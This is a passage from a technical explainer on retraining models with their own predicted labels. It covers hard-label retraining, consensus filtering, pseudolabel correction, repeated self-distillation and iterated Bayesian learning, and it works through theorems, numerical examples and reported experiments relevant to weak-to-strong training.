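Hard labels can also help, provided that the first model actually changes some of them. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, prove this for a very simple classifier. There are two classes, +1 and −1, with a clear gap between them, and each training label is flipped independently with probability p. The classifier multiplies each input by its label and takes the average:

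θ̂₀ = (1/n) Σ ŷᵢxᵢ

The classifier assigns a new input to a class by which side of the resulting plane the input falls on. Retraining replaces each given label ŷᵢ with the classifier's own prediction and takes the average again.

Flipping a fraction p of the labels multiplies the useful signal in the average by 1 − 2p, because each wrong label cancels a right one. At p = 0.4, a fifth of the signal is left, while the random scatter in other directions is as large as before. The first classifier is still likely to be right about inputs far from the boundary. If relabelling reduces the label error to 10%, the factor rises from 0.2 to 0.8. But the new mistakes are no longer random. They follow the first classifier's accidental tilt, which a second average could preserve.

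How much retraining helps depends on the gap between the classes. In a simulation with 300 inputs in 50 dimensions and 40% of labels flipped, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67% when the gap was large. With a smaller gap, accuracy was 68% before and after.

The theorem gives conditions that are sufficient for retraining to help, in the limit where the number of examples n and the number of dimensions d are both large. The flip rate p must be close enough to one half, the data must spread to a similar extent in all directions other than the one that separates the classes, and for a fixed gap n must satisfy

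(d / (1 − 2p)²) · log(d / (1 − 2p)²) ≲ n ≲ d² / (1 − 2p)²

where ≲ ignores constant factors. The lower limit is there because with too few examples the first classifier's labels would be no better than the given ones. Das and colleagues suspect that the upper limit is only a product of their proof. A larger gap lowers the number of examples needed.

A weak supervisor worth using is unlikely to meet these conditions, because its labels should be well above chance and its mistakes aren't independent across examples. The theorem shows that hard relabelling can help in principle, while the accompanying experiments give a better idea of how much it helps.

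Those experiments come from label privacy, where an organisation deliberately randomises some labels so that nobody can be sure of any individual's true one. A setting called ε controls the amount of noise, with lower values meaning more. The researchers trained a model on the noisy labels, relabelled the data and retrained. They did this in two ways, once on all the new labels and once on only the examples where the new label matched the given one. Here are four of their results:

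| | AG News, ε = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | CIFAR-100, ε = 3 | CIFAR-100, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given labels that are correct | 35.5% | 32.6% | 22.4% | 68.1% |
| Predicted labels that are correct | 66.8% | 59.3% | 24.9% | 66.5% |
| Test accuracy, first model | 69.2% | 57.8% | 23.5% | 55.8% |
| Test accuracy, retrained on all | 75.6% | 60.1% | 24.4% | 57.0% |
| Test accuracy, retrained where labels match | 81.0% | 63.8% | 30.0% | 59.5% |

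The experiment on AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, is the closest of these to strong-to-strong training, because the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained language model (a small version of BERT). Full retraining added more than six points.

This worked with nearly two thirds of the labels wrong, though 60% errors ruined the five-item example, because AG News has more classes. With two classes, a 60% error rate makes the wrong label the more common one. In AG News the wrong labels were divided among three categories, about 21% each, so the correct label was still the most common at 35.5%.

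The last column is hard to reconcile with EleutherAI's condition. The predicted labels were slightly less accurate than the given ones, but retraining on them still added about a point. Zhou and colleagues found that more accurate labels produced a worse student. Label accuracy alone therefore doesn't reliably predict whether retraining will help. The kind of mistake probably matters as well. Relabelling on CIFAR-100 removed many random errors, which a network can fit only by memorising each one, and added the network's own errors.

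Das and colleagues also tested human labels, whose mistakes are less random than privacy noise. On a version of CIFAR-100 labeled by people, full retraining raised accuracy from 55.47% to 56.88%. The gain is modest but relevant, because the weak supervisor is meant to stand in for human error.

### Keeping only the labels that match

Das and colleagues retrained only on the examples whose given and predicted labels match, which they call consensus-based retraining. This beat full retraining in every comparison they report. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 3, only 11% of the examples had matching labels, but 76% of those labels were correct, compared with less than 25% in the full set. In the same setting, retraining on the half of the examples on which the model was most confident reached only 25.0% test accuracy, compared with 30.0% for consensus-based retraining. With the human labels, consensus-based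 retraining reached 57.68%.

The filter works because a random error and a model's own independent error seldom produce the same wrong label when there are many classes, such as 100. When there are only two, any two wrong labels match, so the filter is less effective on yes-or-no tasks like EleutherAI's.

The filter cannot remove mistakes that the student has learned from the supervisor. Where the supervisor mislabels whole groups of five, the student predicts the same wrong labels, so the filter keeps them all.

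### Relabelling compared with better first training

Retraining helps less when the first model was already resistant to noise. On DomainNet, a large image dataset, full retraining at ε = 4 raised accuracy from 48.25% to 52.10%. When Das and colleagues used a noise-correction method in the first training run, full retraining raised accuracy only from 58.50% to 58.63%, though the corrected model still gained about two points at a higher noise level. Even so, the results support the suspicion that EleutherAI's first student, which had a loss function meant to discourage imitation, left little for relabelling to fix.

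Early stopping can also keep a student from memorising wrong labels, and it can help far more than a round of relabelling. Das and colleagues trained a larger network on CIFAR-100 at ε = 4. It reached 37.53% accuracy after 40 passes through the data, with a clean validation set to guide training, but only 26.03% after 100 passes without the validation set. Full retraining raised the overtrained model to 28.33%, recovering a fifth of the lost accuracy. So relabelling does reduce overfitting, as EleutherAI hoped, but here it helped much less than preventing the overfitting.

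The same experiments give some support to restarting each round from scratch. In all of them, the researchers retrained from new random weights because this worked better than continuing from the trained model.

### When the mistakes follow a rule

Privacy noise affects examples at random, whereas a weak supervisor's mistakes are systematic. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) therefore assume that the supervisor always gives the same input the same label, right or wrong. They study when a student trained on these labels will correct some of them, an effect they call pseudolabel correction. Their theorem covers the first step, from supervisor to student, but it also helps to explain what a second step can add.

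Their answer depends on which inputs count as neighbours. For text, these might be paraphrases of one another. Two things have to hold:

- The student usually gives neighbouring inputs the same answer.
- Correctly labelled inputs have enough wrongly labelled neighbours. More exactly, take any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled inputs that some possible student would classify correctly and consistently with their neighbours. If the set makes up a share u of all correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours must make up more than c × u of the wrongly labelled ones.

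The second condition is called expansion, and c measures its strength. Together, the two conditions make it hard for a student to learn the supervisor's mistakes. To reproduce a wrong label, the student would also have to give the wrong answer to correctly labelled neighbours, which would lower its accuracy on its training labels.

Let α be the supervisor's error rate within one true class, and let D be the rate at which the student disagrees with the supervisor there. By the same reasoning as for f₁ and f₂ above, the student's true error is at most D + α. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, and that doesn't stray too far from the weak labels, the theorem improves this to

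error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c)

With α = 0.20, D = 0.16 and c = 0.8, the simple bound is 36%, which is too high to show that the student improves on the supervisor's 20% error. The new bound is 12%, well below the supervisor's error. A further term allows for inputs where the student gives neighbours different labels, and a more general version of the theorem requires only that the student gives most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours.

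In the five-item example, an item's neighbours are the other members of its group. When errors are random, a mislabelled item usually has correctly labelled neighbours, so there is expansion. When the supervisor mislabels a whole group, none of its items has a correctly labelled neighbour, and the student can learn the mistake without penalty.

Lang and colleagues tested their account on film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained model's representation of the text. To estimate the expansion, they used paraphrases generated by a language model as neighbours.

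| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion, c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Theorem's limit on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, where expansion was weaker. The theorem's bounds correctly predicted the direction of the result in both cases. These results cover only one dataset and one rule, and the expansion figures are approximate because finding the exact worst case is computationally intractable.

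A student trained on labels from the same rule can also fail to improve on them. A classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", matching every weak label and correcting no errors. A better representation makes the errors harder to copy, because it places a review that calls a film's villain horrible and the film wonderful near other favourable reviews.

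### Students that can learn the mistakes

One objection is that a capable enough student could also learn the supervisor's rule. It could recognise both that a review is favourable and that the supervisor will call it negative because of one word. It would then not have to label the review as it labels similar ones, and predicting the supervisor's mistake would reduce its training loss. On this view, the student beats its supervisor only while its ability, data or training time is limited, and the advantage should disappear as the gap between the two models grows.

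In the original weak-to-strong experiments, larger students reproduced fewer of the supervisor's errors. A larger model doesn't automatically contain a copy of a smaller one, and the smaller model's errors may not be salient to it. But those experiments used limited data and short training, and some students still began to overfit to their supervisors before training ended. The results don't show what would happen with a much stronger student and far more labels.

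If the first student has learned the supervisor's mistakes, relabelling can't remove them, because the student repeats them in the new labels and the fresh copy learns them.

The objection is stronger for the second step than for the first. A fresh copy can always imitate its predecessor, because it has the same architecture and starting weights, and f₁ is itself a setting of those weights that reproduces every new label. A student may be unable to imitate a weak supervisor of a different size and design, and this difficulty kept the first student from learning its supervisor's mistakes. Without it, any improvement has to come from the other source, smoothing away random errors that the first student partly memorised. A student that stopped training early may have memorised very few.

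## Why do the gains run out when the loop is repeated?

In the half-remembering example, relabelling removed errors for two rounds and then changed nothing. Further rounds did no harm because the student always reproduced each group's average label exactly and shrank only the deviations from it. Trained models rarely preserve the averages this exactly. Whatever keeps a model from copying its labels exactly, such as a penalty on large weights, also distorts the correct part of the labels, though usually less than it reduces the errors. After several rounds, there is little error left to remove, but the damage to the correct part keeps adding up.

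Two papers work this out exactly for simple models. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) reuses the same inputs in every round, as plain strong-to-strong training does, while *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) draws new inputs each time.

### The same inputs in every round

Mobahi and colleagues fit a function f to K training points by minimising

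average squared error on the labels + c × R(f)

where R(f) penalises complicated functions (in their worked example, functions that bend sharply) and c sets the strength of the penalty. The fitted function's predictions on the training points are

predictions = G(G + cI)⁻¹ × labels

Here G is a K × K matrix that records how similar each pair of training inputs is, and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors of G are patterns of labels across the training set, and any set of labels is a sum of these patterns. Each pattern has an eigenvalue d, which is large if the model can fit the pattern cheaply. A slow wave has a large d, and labels that jump up and down from one point to the next have a small one. Multiplying pattern k by G just scales it by dₖ, so one fit scales it by

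dₖ / (dₖ + c)

If the next copy trains on these predictions with the same c, it applies the same factor again. After m fits, a fraction (dₖ / (dₖ + c))ᵐ of the original pattern is left.

Take three patterns with d = 10, 1 and 0.1, and let c = 0.5. Suppose that the true labels consist of one unit of the first pattern, and that label noise adds 0.6 units of each of the other two. The last column gives the squared distance between the predictions and the truth:

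| Number of fits | Left of d = 10 (truth) | Left of d = 1 (noise) | Left of d = 0.1 (noise) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.172 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.0001 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.017 | almost 0 | 0.149 |

The error falls for three rounds of relabelling and then rises, because repeated fitting removes some of the true signal along with the noise. By the tenth fit, almost all the noise is gone, but 39% of the signal has been lost too.

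Four light fits do better than the best single fit, which uses c ≈ 2.15 with no relabelling and has an error of 0.068, because repetition separates the patterns more sharply. The four light fits cut the d = 1 pattern to 0.20 and leave 0.82 of the d = 10 pattern, whereas a single fit strong enough to cut the d = 1 pattern as much would leave only 0.71 of the d = 10 pattern.

But this works only if the penalty in each round is lighter than the one a researcher would choose for a model trained once. If the first student already uses the best single penalty, relabelling once with the same penalty raises the error from 0.068 to 0.108. A well-tuned first student can therefore already be past the point of lowest error before any relabelling. This is another reason to expect little from relabelling by EleutherAI's heavily restrained first student.

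The example also favors the loop because all the truth is in the pattern with the largest d. If the truth were in the d = 0.1 pattern, the first fit would remove 83% of it, and every later round would make the result worse.

### A fixed tolerance instead of a fixed penalty

Holding c constant is a simplification. The paper instead fixes a tolerance ε, and each fit is the simplest function whose average squared error on the current labels is at most ε. The labels shrink each round, so the same tolerance allows proportionally more distortion, and c rises.

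Fixing the tolerance instead of the penalty can make a great difference. Suppose we fix the tolerance at the level that gives c = 0.5 in the first fit of the example above. In the second fit, c rises to about 7.2 and the error rises from 0.172 to 0.202. After the third fit, about 1.5% of the true pattern is left. With the same labels and the same first student, a fixed penalty gave three rounds of improvement, while a fixed tolerance gave none.

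Eventually the labels become so small that a function equal to zero everywhere is within the tolerance. It is also the least complicated function there is, so the next fit returns it, and so does every fit after that. Mobahi and colleagues call this collapse. They prove that it can't happen before

(‖y₀‖ / √(Kε) − 1) / κ

rounds, where ‖y₀‖ is the length of the original label vector and κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. The ratio in the bracket compares the typical size of a label with the typical error that the tolerance allows.

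This is a guaranteed minimum, and often a very loose one. With κ = 100, as in the example, the labels would have to be 101 times the size of the permitted error before the formula guaranteed even one round. The formula is more useful for showing the effect of the tolerance. A tighter tolerance permits more rounds, and the paper proves that it also separates the patterns more sharply by the end of the guaranteed rounds. This agrees with the arithmetic above, where a very small c and very many fits can reduce the error in the three-pattern example to about 0.036, which is lower than four fits at c = 0.5 can achieve.

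The paper's worked example uses eleven noisy points from a sine wave. The first refits improve the curve, but later ones flatten it too much, and the solution collapses after the initial fit and three refits.

### More than ten rounds with image networks

Mobahi and colleagues then tested whether neural networks behave the same way. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then retrained it on its own soft predictions for more than ten rounds. They repeated each chain of rounds ten times from different random weights. Test accuracy rose at first and then declined. Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds, which is expected if each round regularises more strongly than the last. The pattern was similar with squared loss and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They also report consistent results for VGG-16, an older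 design.

Apparently nobody had observed the decline before, because earlier experiments had stopped after one or two rounds. Furlanello and colleagues did see a slight rise in error in their third generation, but it was small enough to be chance.

Repeated relabelling regularises a network differently from early stopping, although both leave a model that fits its original labels less well. The researchers recorded the training loss after each round of relabelling, then trained new networks once, from scratch, until they reached the same losses. The new networks' test accuracy differed from that of the relabelled networks. This is in line with the theory, in which a looser tolerance on a single fit can't sharpen the contrast between patterns as repetition does.

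The experiment shows that repeated relabelling can eventually hurt a deep network. But its networks learned from the standard CIFAR labels, which are nearly all correct, so we can infer little about how many rounds would help a network trained on bad labels.

### New inputs in every round

The model in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* is a linear regression with no penalty and more features, p, than training examples, n. The first model fits n noisy labels exactly, using the smallest weights that can. In each round, the researcher draws n new inputs, labels them with the current model, and fits a new model to those labels in the same way.

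At first sight nothing should change, because the new labels contain no noise and the new model fits them perfectly. But n inputs span only n of the p dimensions. The new inputs carry no information about the weights in the remaining dimensions, and the smallest-weights rule sets those to zero. In symbols, the weights after round t are

β̂ₜ = Pₜ β̂ₜ₋₁

where Pₜ is the projection onto the dimensions that the new inputs span. If p = 2n, each round discards half of the dimensions, and a different half every time.

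To see what this does to signal and noise, Wu and colleagues first assume that the inputs have variance s in one direction and 1 in all others, with s much larger than 1. The true weights lie entirely in the strong direction and have squared length r². The original labels have noise variance σ², and τ is p/n − 1. The result can be derived by combining three facts about random projections when n and p are large.

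1. The noise in the weights has no preferred direction. Projecting it onto n of p dimensions keeps, on average, a fraction n/p = 1/(1 + τ) of its squared length.
2. The inputs vary so much in the strong direction that their span nearly contains it. Each fit therefore keeps most of the signal, multiplying it by q = s/(s + τ).
3. Projecting the signal also tilts it slightly, which leaves a small component in random other directions. Its squared length is q(1 − q) times that of the signal before the projection, and it counts as new noise.

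The risk, meaning the expected squared error on new inputs, is then the sum of two parts:

risk(t) = B(t) + V(t)

B(t) = r²s(1 − qᵗ⁺¹)²

V(0) = σ²/τ + r²q(1 − q)

V(t) = V(t − 1)/(1 + τ) + r²q²ᵗ · q(1 − q)

B is the error from losing part of the true weights, which the paper calls signal forgetting. The factor s appears because the inputs vary s times as much in that direction, so a mistake there adds s times as much to the error. V is the stochastic error, which starts with the noise from the original labels. It loses the fraction τ/(1 + τ) each round but also gains a little from the tilting of the signal. As the rounds continue, B can only grow, while V tends to zero.

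With s = 25, τ = 1, r² = 1 and σ² = 4, the formulas give:

| Round | Signal forgetting | Stochastic error | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first model) | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |
| Limit | 25 | 0 | 25 |

(The first row doesn't quite add up because of rounding.)

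The risk falls and then rises as the loop is repeated. The first round removes almost half of the error and the third removes about a fifth of what remains. From the thirteenth round on, the model is worse than the one that started the loop. With more rounds, the risk approaches 25, which is the risk of a model that predicts zero for every input.

The stochastic error halves every round, so each round has half as much noise to remove as the one before. The error from signal forgetting accelerates in the early rounds, because the fraction of signal lost grows roughly in proportion to the number of fits and the error is the square of that fraction. For large s, this error is approximately r²(t + 1)²τ²/s. The first round therefore offers the best trade-off between noise removed and signal lost for any reasonable first student.

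Wu and colleagues also simulated inputs whose variance declines gradually from one feature to the next, with 500 examples per round, and found the same U-shaped error curve. They then trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 new images per round and randomly corrupting some of the first model's training labels. With 40% of the labels corrupted, test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds and then rose to 45.0%. With 80% corrupted, it fell in all four rounds. The theory predicts this difference because a noisier start leaves more noise to remove, but four rounds are too few to tell whether error would eventually have risen in the 80% case too.

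### How the two models compare

The factor s/(s + τ) has the same form as d/(d + c). If the truth has components in several directions, each has its own variance s and shrinks at its own rate. With τ = 1, a component with s = 25 keeps 85% of its size after four fits, and one with s = 2 keeps 20%. In both models, then, the loop filters out weak patterns more than strong ones, and repetition makes the filter stricter.

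The two models differ in where the filter comes from. In the first, the researcher imposes it through a penalty or a tolerance. In the second, it results from a shortage of inputs, since τ depends only on p/n, and a larger batch of new inputs weakens the filter. If n reaches p, the new model recovers its predecessor's weights exactly, and repeating the loop changes nothing. Retraining on new unlabelled inputs helps here because it loses noise more readily than signal, even though the inputs add no information about the truth.

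In *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) study a single round with new inputs, after which the old and new models' predictions are averaged. They find that more unlabelled data doesn't always lower the error, even with the best possible average.

### When the curve is not U-shaped

Sometimes the risk rises from the start. In the example above, the first round helps only if σ² is greater than about 0.24. At σ² = 0.2, one round raises the risk from 0.27 to 0.29, because losing signal adds more error than removing noise takes away. Das and Sanghavi's small losses with clean labels are the same effect.

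The curve also has no turning point if the inputs vary equally in all directions (s = 1). Signal and noise then fade at matching rates, and the formulas above simplify to

risk(t) = r² + (σ²/τ − r²/(1 + τ)) / (1 + τ)ᵗ

The risk moves steadily towards r², the risk of always predicting zero. It falls only if it started above r², so if relabelling helps, the first model was worse than always predicting zero. An appendix to the paper gives a slightly different condition, from a formula that leaves out the tilting of the signal. The two conditions agree when τ = 1.

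At the other extreme, a very large s protects the signal almost completely. If s were 2,500 instead of 25, signal forgetting after five rounds would be about 0.014 instead of 1.10. The risk eventually rises for any finite s, but with a very large s it keeps falling for as many rounds as anyone is likely to run.

### Error can rise while the ranking improves

The risk in these formulas is squared error, which increases when predictions are too small, while accuracy and ROC AUC are mostly unaffected. For example, multiplying every prediction by 0.6 doesn't change the ranking, and it doesn't change the classification either if the threshold between two classes is zero.

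In the example with s = 25, the correlation between the model's predictions and the true values rises from 0.92 for the first model to 0.985 after three rounds and 0.998 after ten. The risk is almost three times as high after ten rounds as after three, even though the ranking is better, only because the scale of the predictions is wrong.

The ranking does eventually get worse if the truth has a weaker component that fades faster than the rest. Add a second component to the example, also with r² = 1 but in a direction where the inputs have variance 5. The correlation now rises from 0.93 to 0.97 after three rounds, falls to 0.94 after ten and tends to about 0.91, below its starting value. The lasting damage comes from losing the finer part of the task while keeping the coarse part. It develops slowly, and the correlation worsens much less than the squared error does.

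So a U-shaped curve in squared error doesn't imply an equally deep one in ROC AUC, the measure EleutherAI used. The image experiments show that accuracy can decline too, but those networks had to tell apart 10 or 100 classes, some of which presumably differ only slightly.

### Models that fit their labels exactly

If c = 0 in the first model, the factor d/(d + c) equals 1 for every pattern, so relabelling changes nothing, as Mobahi and colleagues point out. Relabelling also changes nothing in the second model if the researcher reuses the original inputs. The weights from the first round of training already lie in the space those inputs span, so projecting them onto it again has no effect.

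A gain therefore requires a penalty, early stopping, or inputs that the student hasn't trained on, because otherwise the student can copy its training labels when it relabels the inputs. In these models, any setting of the loop that removes noise also loses some signal, except in the limit where the signal is infinitely strong.

Retraining can still help when a model fits its training data almost, but not exactly. In an appendix, Mobahi and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on its own hard labels. The network had fitted its training data almost perfectly, so only a small fraction of the labels changed. Test accuracy still improved, which they found surprising and tentatively connected to learning from noisy labels. The theory does not readily explain this result, since it deals with squared error and soft predictions.

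### Repeated rounds that keep the original labels

Both models drop the original labels after the first fit. Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, study what happens in linear regression when later rounds keep using those labels. They use the same mixture as Das and Sanghavi, which gives the previous model's prediction weight ξ and the original label weight 1 − ξ, but the researcher can choose a different ξ for each round, including negative values. Setting every ξ to 1 gives the pure loop.

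With the best choice of weights, extra rounds never hurt. This is true almost by definition, because a researcher who gains nothing from another round can choose weights that reproduce the previous result. How much they can help is less obvious. In the pure loop, a direction that the first fit shrinks by a factor a ends up shrunk by a², a³ and so on, and the researcher can only decide when to stop. With mixing, the final factor is a polynomial in a whose coefficients the researcher controls. A polynomial with enough coefficients can take any chosen value at each of r different points. So if the data has r directions, all with different strengths, r rounds are enough to give each direction its own ideal amount of shrinkage:

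θⱼ² / (θⱼ² + σ²/sⱼ²)

Here θⱼ is the true weight in direction j, σ² is the noise variance, and sⱼ is the strength of the data in that direction (its singular value). Directions with a lot of signal are kept almost entirely, and directions with none go to zero. The pure loop can do this only if the signal happens to lie where the data is strongest.

Pareek and colleagues prove that for some problems, r rounds reduce the error by a factor of about r compared with the best ordinary ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights). They state the same order of improvement over a single round, but the constant in that proof is about 1/500, so it guarantees an advantage only when r is above about 500. In a synthetic problem with four directions, each of the four rounds still lowered the error. The advantage over ridge regression disappears if all the directions are equally strong,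 or if the signal is spread equally over them.

*Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur, 2026) extends the result to random inputs and error on new data. If the inputs vary unusually strongly in k directions, each to a different degree, k rounds are optimal among a broad class of estimators that shrink each direction separately, and fewer rounds are strictly worse. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, ridge regression is already optimal.

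Pareek and colleagues tested three small real-world regression datasets and found uneven gains. On an air quality dataset, test error was 2.01 for ridge regression, 1.99 after one round and 1.06 after two. On a household energy use dataset, neither one nor two rounds improved on ridge regression.

The weights that produced the air-quality result were ξ₁ = −0.9 and ξ₂ = −16.2. A negative ξ pushes the student away from its predecessor's predictions, and a value as large as −16 greatly magnifies the difference between those predictions and the labels. The researchers could choose such values safely because they had a validation set with true labels. Strong-to-strong training has no true labels to validate against or mix in. It has only the weak supervisor's labels, which contain systematic mistakes.

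Negative weights make sense when the first model has lost too much signal. Suppose it keeps half of some noiseless pattern and its successor keeps a quarter. Another round would move further from the truth, but three times the first model minus twice the second restores the full pattern. Dang and colleagues use combinations of this kind for a model whose training data is no longer available. A student trained only on the model's labels for new inputs can be much worse than the model itself, but the best combination of the two beats the original for almost every choice of penalties. They also prove that unlabelled data alone isn't enough to find the right combination, so the method needs at least a few true labels.

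### From regression to fine-tuned language models

None of these papers tests a language model, so applying their results to one is a large extrapolation. Mobahi and colleagues justify extending their analysis to neural networks by citing a known result that extremely wide networks, trained in small steps with squared loss, behave like the kind of regression they analyse. They acknowledge that networks of realistic width may not behave this way. Wu and colleagues leave both nonlinear models and reused data as open problems.

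The regression models also shrink towards zero because they start there, whereas a strong student starts from pretrained weights. If fine-tuning does behave like regression around those weights, it fits the difference between the labels and the pretrained model's predictions, and this difference fades from round to round. The loop would then drift back towards the pretrained model's predictions, which may be a lot better than zero if pretraining has already taught the model most of the task. Which patterns last longest would depend on how strongly the pretrained model represents them.

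Another difference is that fine-tuning often relies on early stopping more than on a penalty. For regression by gradient descent, m steps of size η multiply a pattern by

1 − (1 − ηd)ᵐ

With η = 0.05 and m = 20, ten fits leave more than 99.99% of the d = 10 pattern but only about 1% of the d = 1 pattern. With the penalty, ten fits left only 61% of the d = 10 pattern. A loop that relies on early stopping might therefore lose its strongest patterns far more slowly than one that uses the penalty, and its error might level off for a long time where the penalty version's error rises sharply. This calculation is about regression, but it is a reason not to expect a pronounced U-shaped error curve in every experiment.

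The most serious mismatch is probably in the noise. Both theories assume random label errors, which add only a little noise to any one strong pattern, but a weak supervisor's systematic mistakes can form a strong pattern of their own. The filter favors strong patterns whether or not they are true, so it filters out mistakes only if they are weak. In the three-pattern example, a systematic error in the d = 10 direction would keep 82% of its size after four fits, just as the truth does.

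The language-model experiments so far can't settle much of this, partly because one or two rounds are too few to trace a curve. EleutherAI found no consistent gain, which the theory predicts for a student that starts near the bottom of the U. But the result would be the same if the supervisor's mistakes were systematic and the filter left them in place. Training the first student with less regularisation would help to tell these explanations apart. That student should be worse than the original but improve with relabelling if the mistakes are mostly random, whereas relabelling should do little for either student if they are systematic.

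## Does the loop converge to whatever the model finds most salient?

Repeated relabelling favours patterns that a model fits easily, whether or not they are true. In a parenthetical remark, EleutherAI's researchers suggest that after many rounds the student might end up computing the function it finds most salient, even if that function is unrelated to its training task. Suppose the task is to judge whether political statements are true, but the pretrained model finds it easier to judge whether they are left-wing. The student might mostly judge truth at first, but after many rounds judge whether statements are left-wing instead.

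This is a conjecture, and it will stay vague until salience is defined precisely. But EleutherAI also compares salience to a Bayesian prior, and a theorem describes what happens when learners with the same prior learn from one another in turn.

### A chain of Bayesian learners

Iterated learning is a process in which each learner learns from data that the previous learner produced. Linguists use it to study how languages change, since everyone learns to speak from people who once had to learn themselves. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain leads if every learner does the following:

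1. Start with a prior P(h), the same for all learners, over the possible hypotheses h.
2. See data d from the previous learner and compute the posterior, P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h)/P(d).
3. Pick one hypothesis at random, using the posterior probabilities.
4. Produce new data from that hypothesis for the next learner.

In strong-to-strong training, the fresh copy of the pretrained model is the new learner, the function it learns is the hypothesis, and its labels are the data.

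Griffiths and Kalish prove that the probability of a learner holding hypothesis h tends to P(h), whatever data started the chain. The main step is short. Suppose one learner's hypothesis already follows the prior. Its data then have the distribution P(d), and the next learner holds h with probability

Σ P(h|d)P(d) = Σ P(d|h)P(h) = P(h)

where both sums run over all possible data. Once the chain has reached the prior, it therefore stays there. It gets there from any starting point, provided that learners can sometimes move from each hypothesis to every other. Intuitively, the original data influence the chain only once, while the prior influences it in every generation.

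Under the theorem, the chain converges to a distribution, so it keeps moving between hypotheses and visits each one in proportion to its prior probability. It settles on the most salient function, as EleutherAI conjectured, only if the prior gives that function nearly all the weight.

### Two hypotheses and one observation

Suppose two hypotheses, A with a prior of 0.7 and B with a prior of 0.3, give opposite answers to every question. Each learner sees one answer from the previous learner, and that answer matches the previous learner's hypothesis with probability 0.8.

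If the answer fits A, the new learner's posterior for A is

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90

If it fits B, the posterior for A is

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37

A learner who holds B gives an answer that fits A 20% of the time, so the next learner holds A with probability 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.37 ≈ 0.48. Repeating the calculation gives the probability of holding A in each generation:

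| Starting hypothesis | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| A | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The difference between the rows shrinks to about a third of its size each generation, so after four generations the chain's starting point has little effect.

Four rounds are enough to erase almost everything the original labels taught. This is harmful if hypothesis B is the intended task, but it helps if the intended task is A, because the chain then started from the wrong function.

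### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

A learner could also always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior instead of drawing one at random. In the example, an answer that fits B lowers A's posterior to 0.37, so the learner picks B, and it picks A when the answer fits A. The chain therefore switches 20% of the time in either direction. Starting from B, the probability of holding A is 0.20, 0.32, 0.39 and 0.44 over the first four steps and tends to 0.50, although the prior favours A.

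If the prior for A were above 0.8, however, a single answer could never outweigh it, and every learner would pick A from the first generation on. Depending on its strength, the prior can therefore either have no effect on these learners or fully determine what they pick.

The outcome also depends on how often the hypotheses agree. If A and B give the same answer to half of the questions, those questions provide no evidence for either, so the learner picks A because it has the higher prior. Griffiths and Kalish's formula then gives A a long-run probability of 0.86, more than its prior of 0.7. In general, they expect chains of this kind to gather around the hypotheses with the highest prior, with a spread that depends on the noise in the data. This prediction is closer to EleutherAI's conjecture than the result for learners who sample is.

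It isn't obvious which kind of learner a fine-tuned language model resembles. Griffiths and Kalish note that training a neural network by gradient descent can be interpreted as picking the most probable hypothesis. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes using iterated learning on tasks such as estimating proportions to tell whether a language model samples or decides deterministically. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) rely on the convergence theorem to infer a model's priors, but warn that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners.

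### Why two rounds are too few

The chain in the example forgets quickly because each learner sees only one answer. With more answers, a learner can identify its predecessor's hypothesis more reliably, and the chain rarely switches. The limit is still 0.70 for learners who sample, but the time to approach it grows enormously. This table uses the same priors and the same 80% reliability, and every chain starts from B:

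| Answers per generation | Chance of A after one generation | After two | Generations until the chance reaches 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 63% | 1 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 |
| 10 | 3.8% | 7.4% | 13 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 154 |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | about 18 billion |

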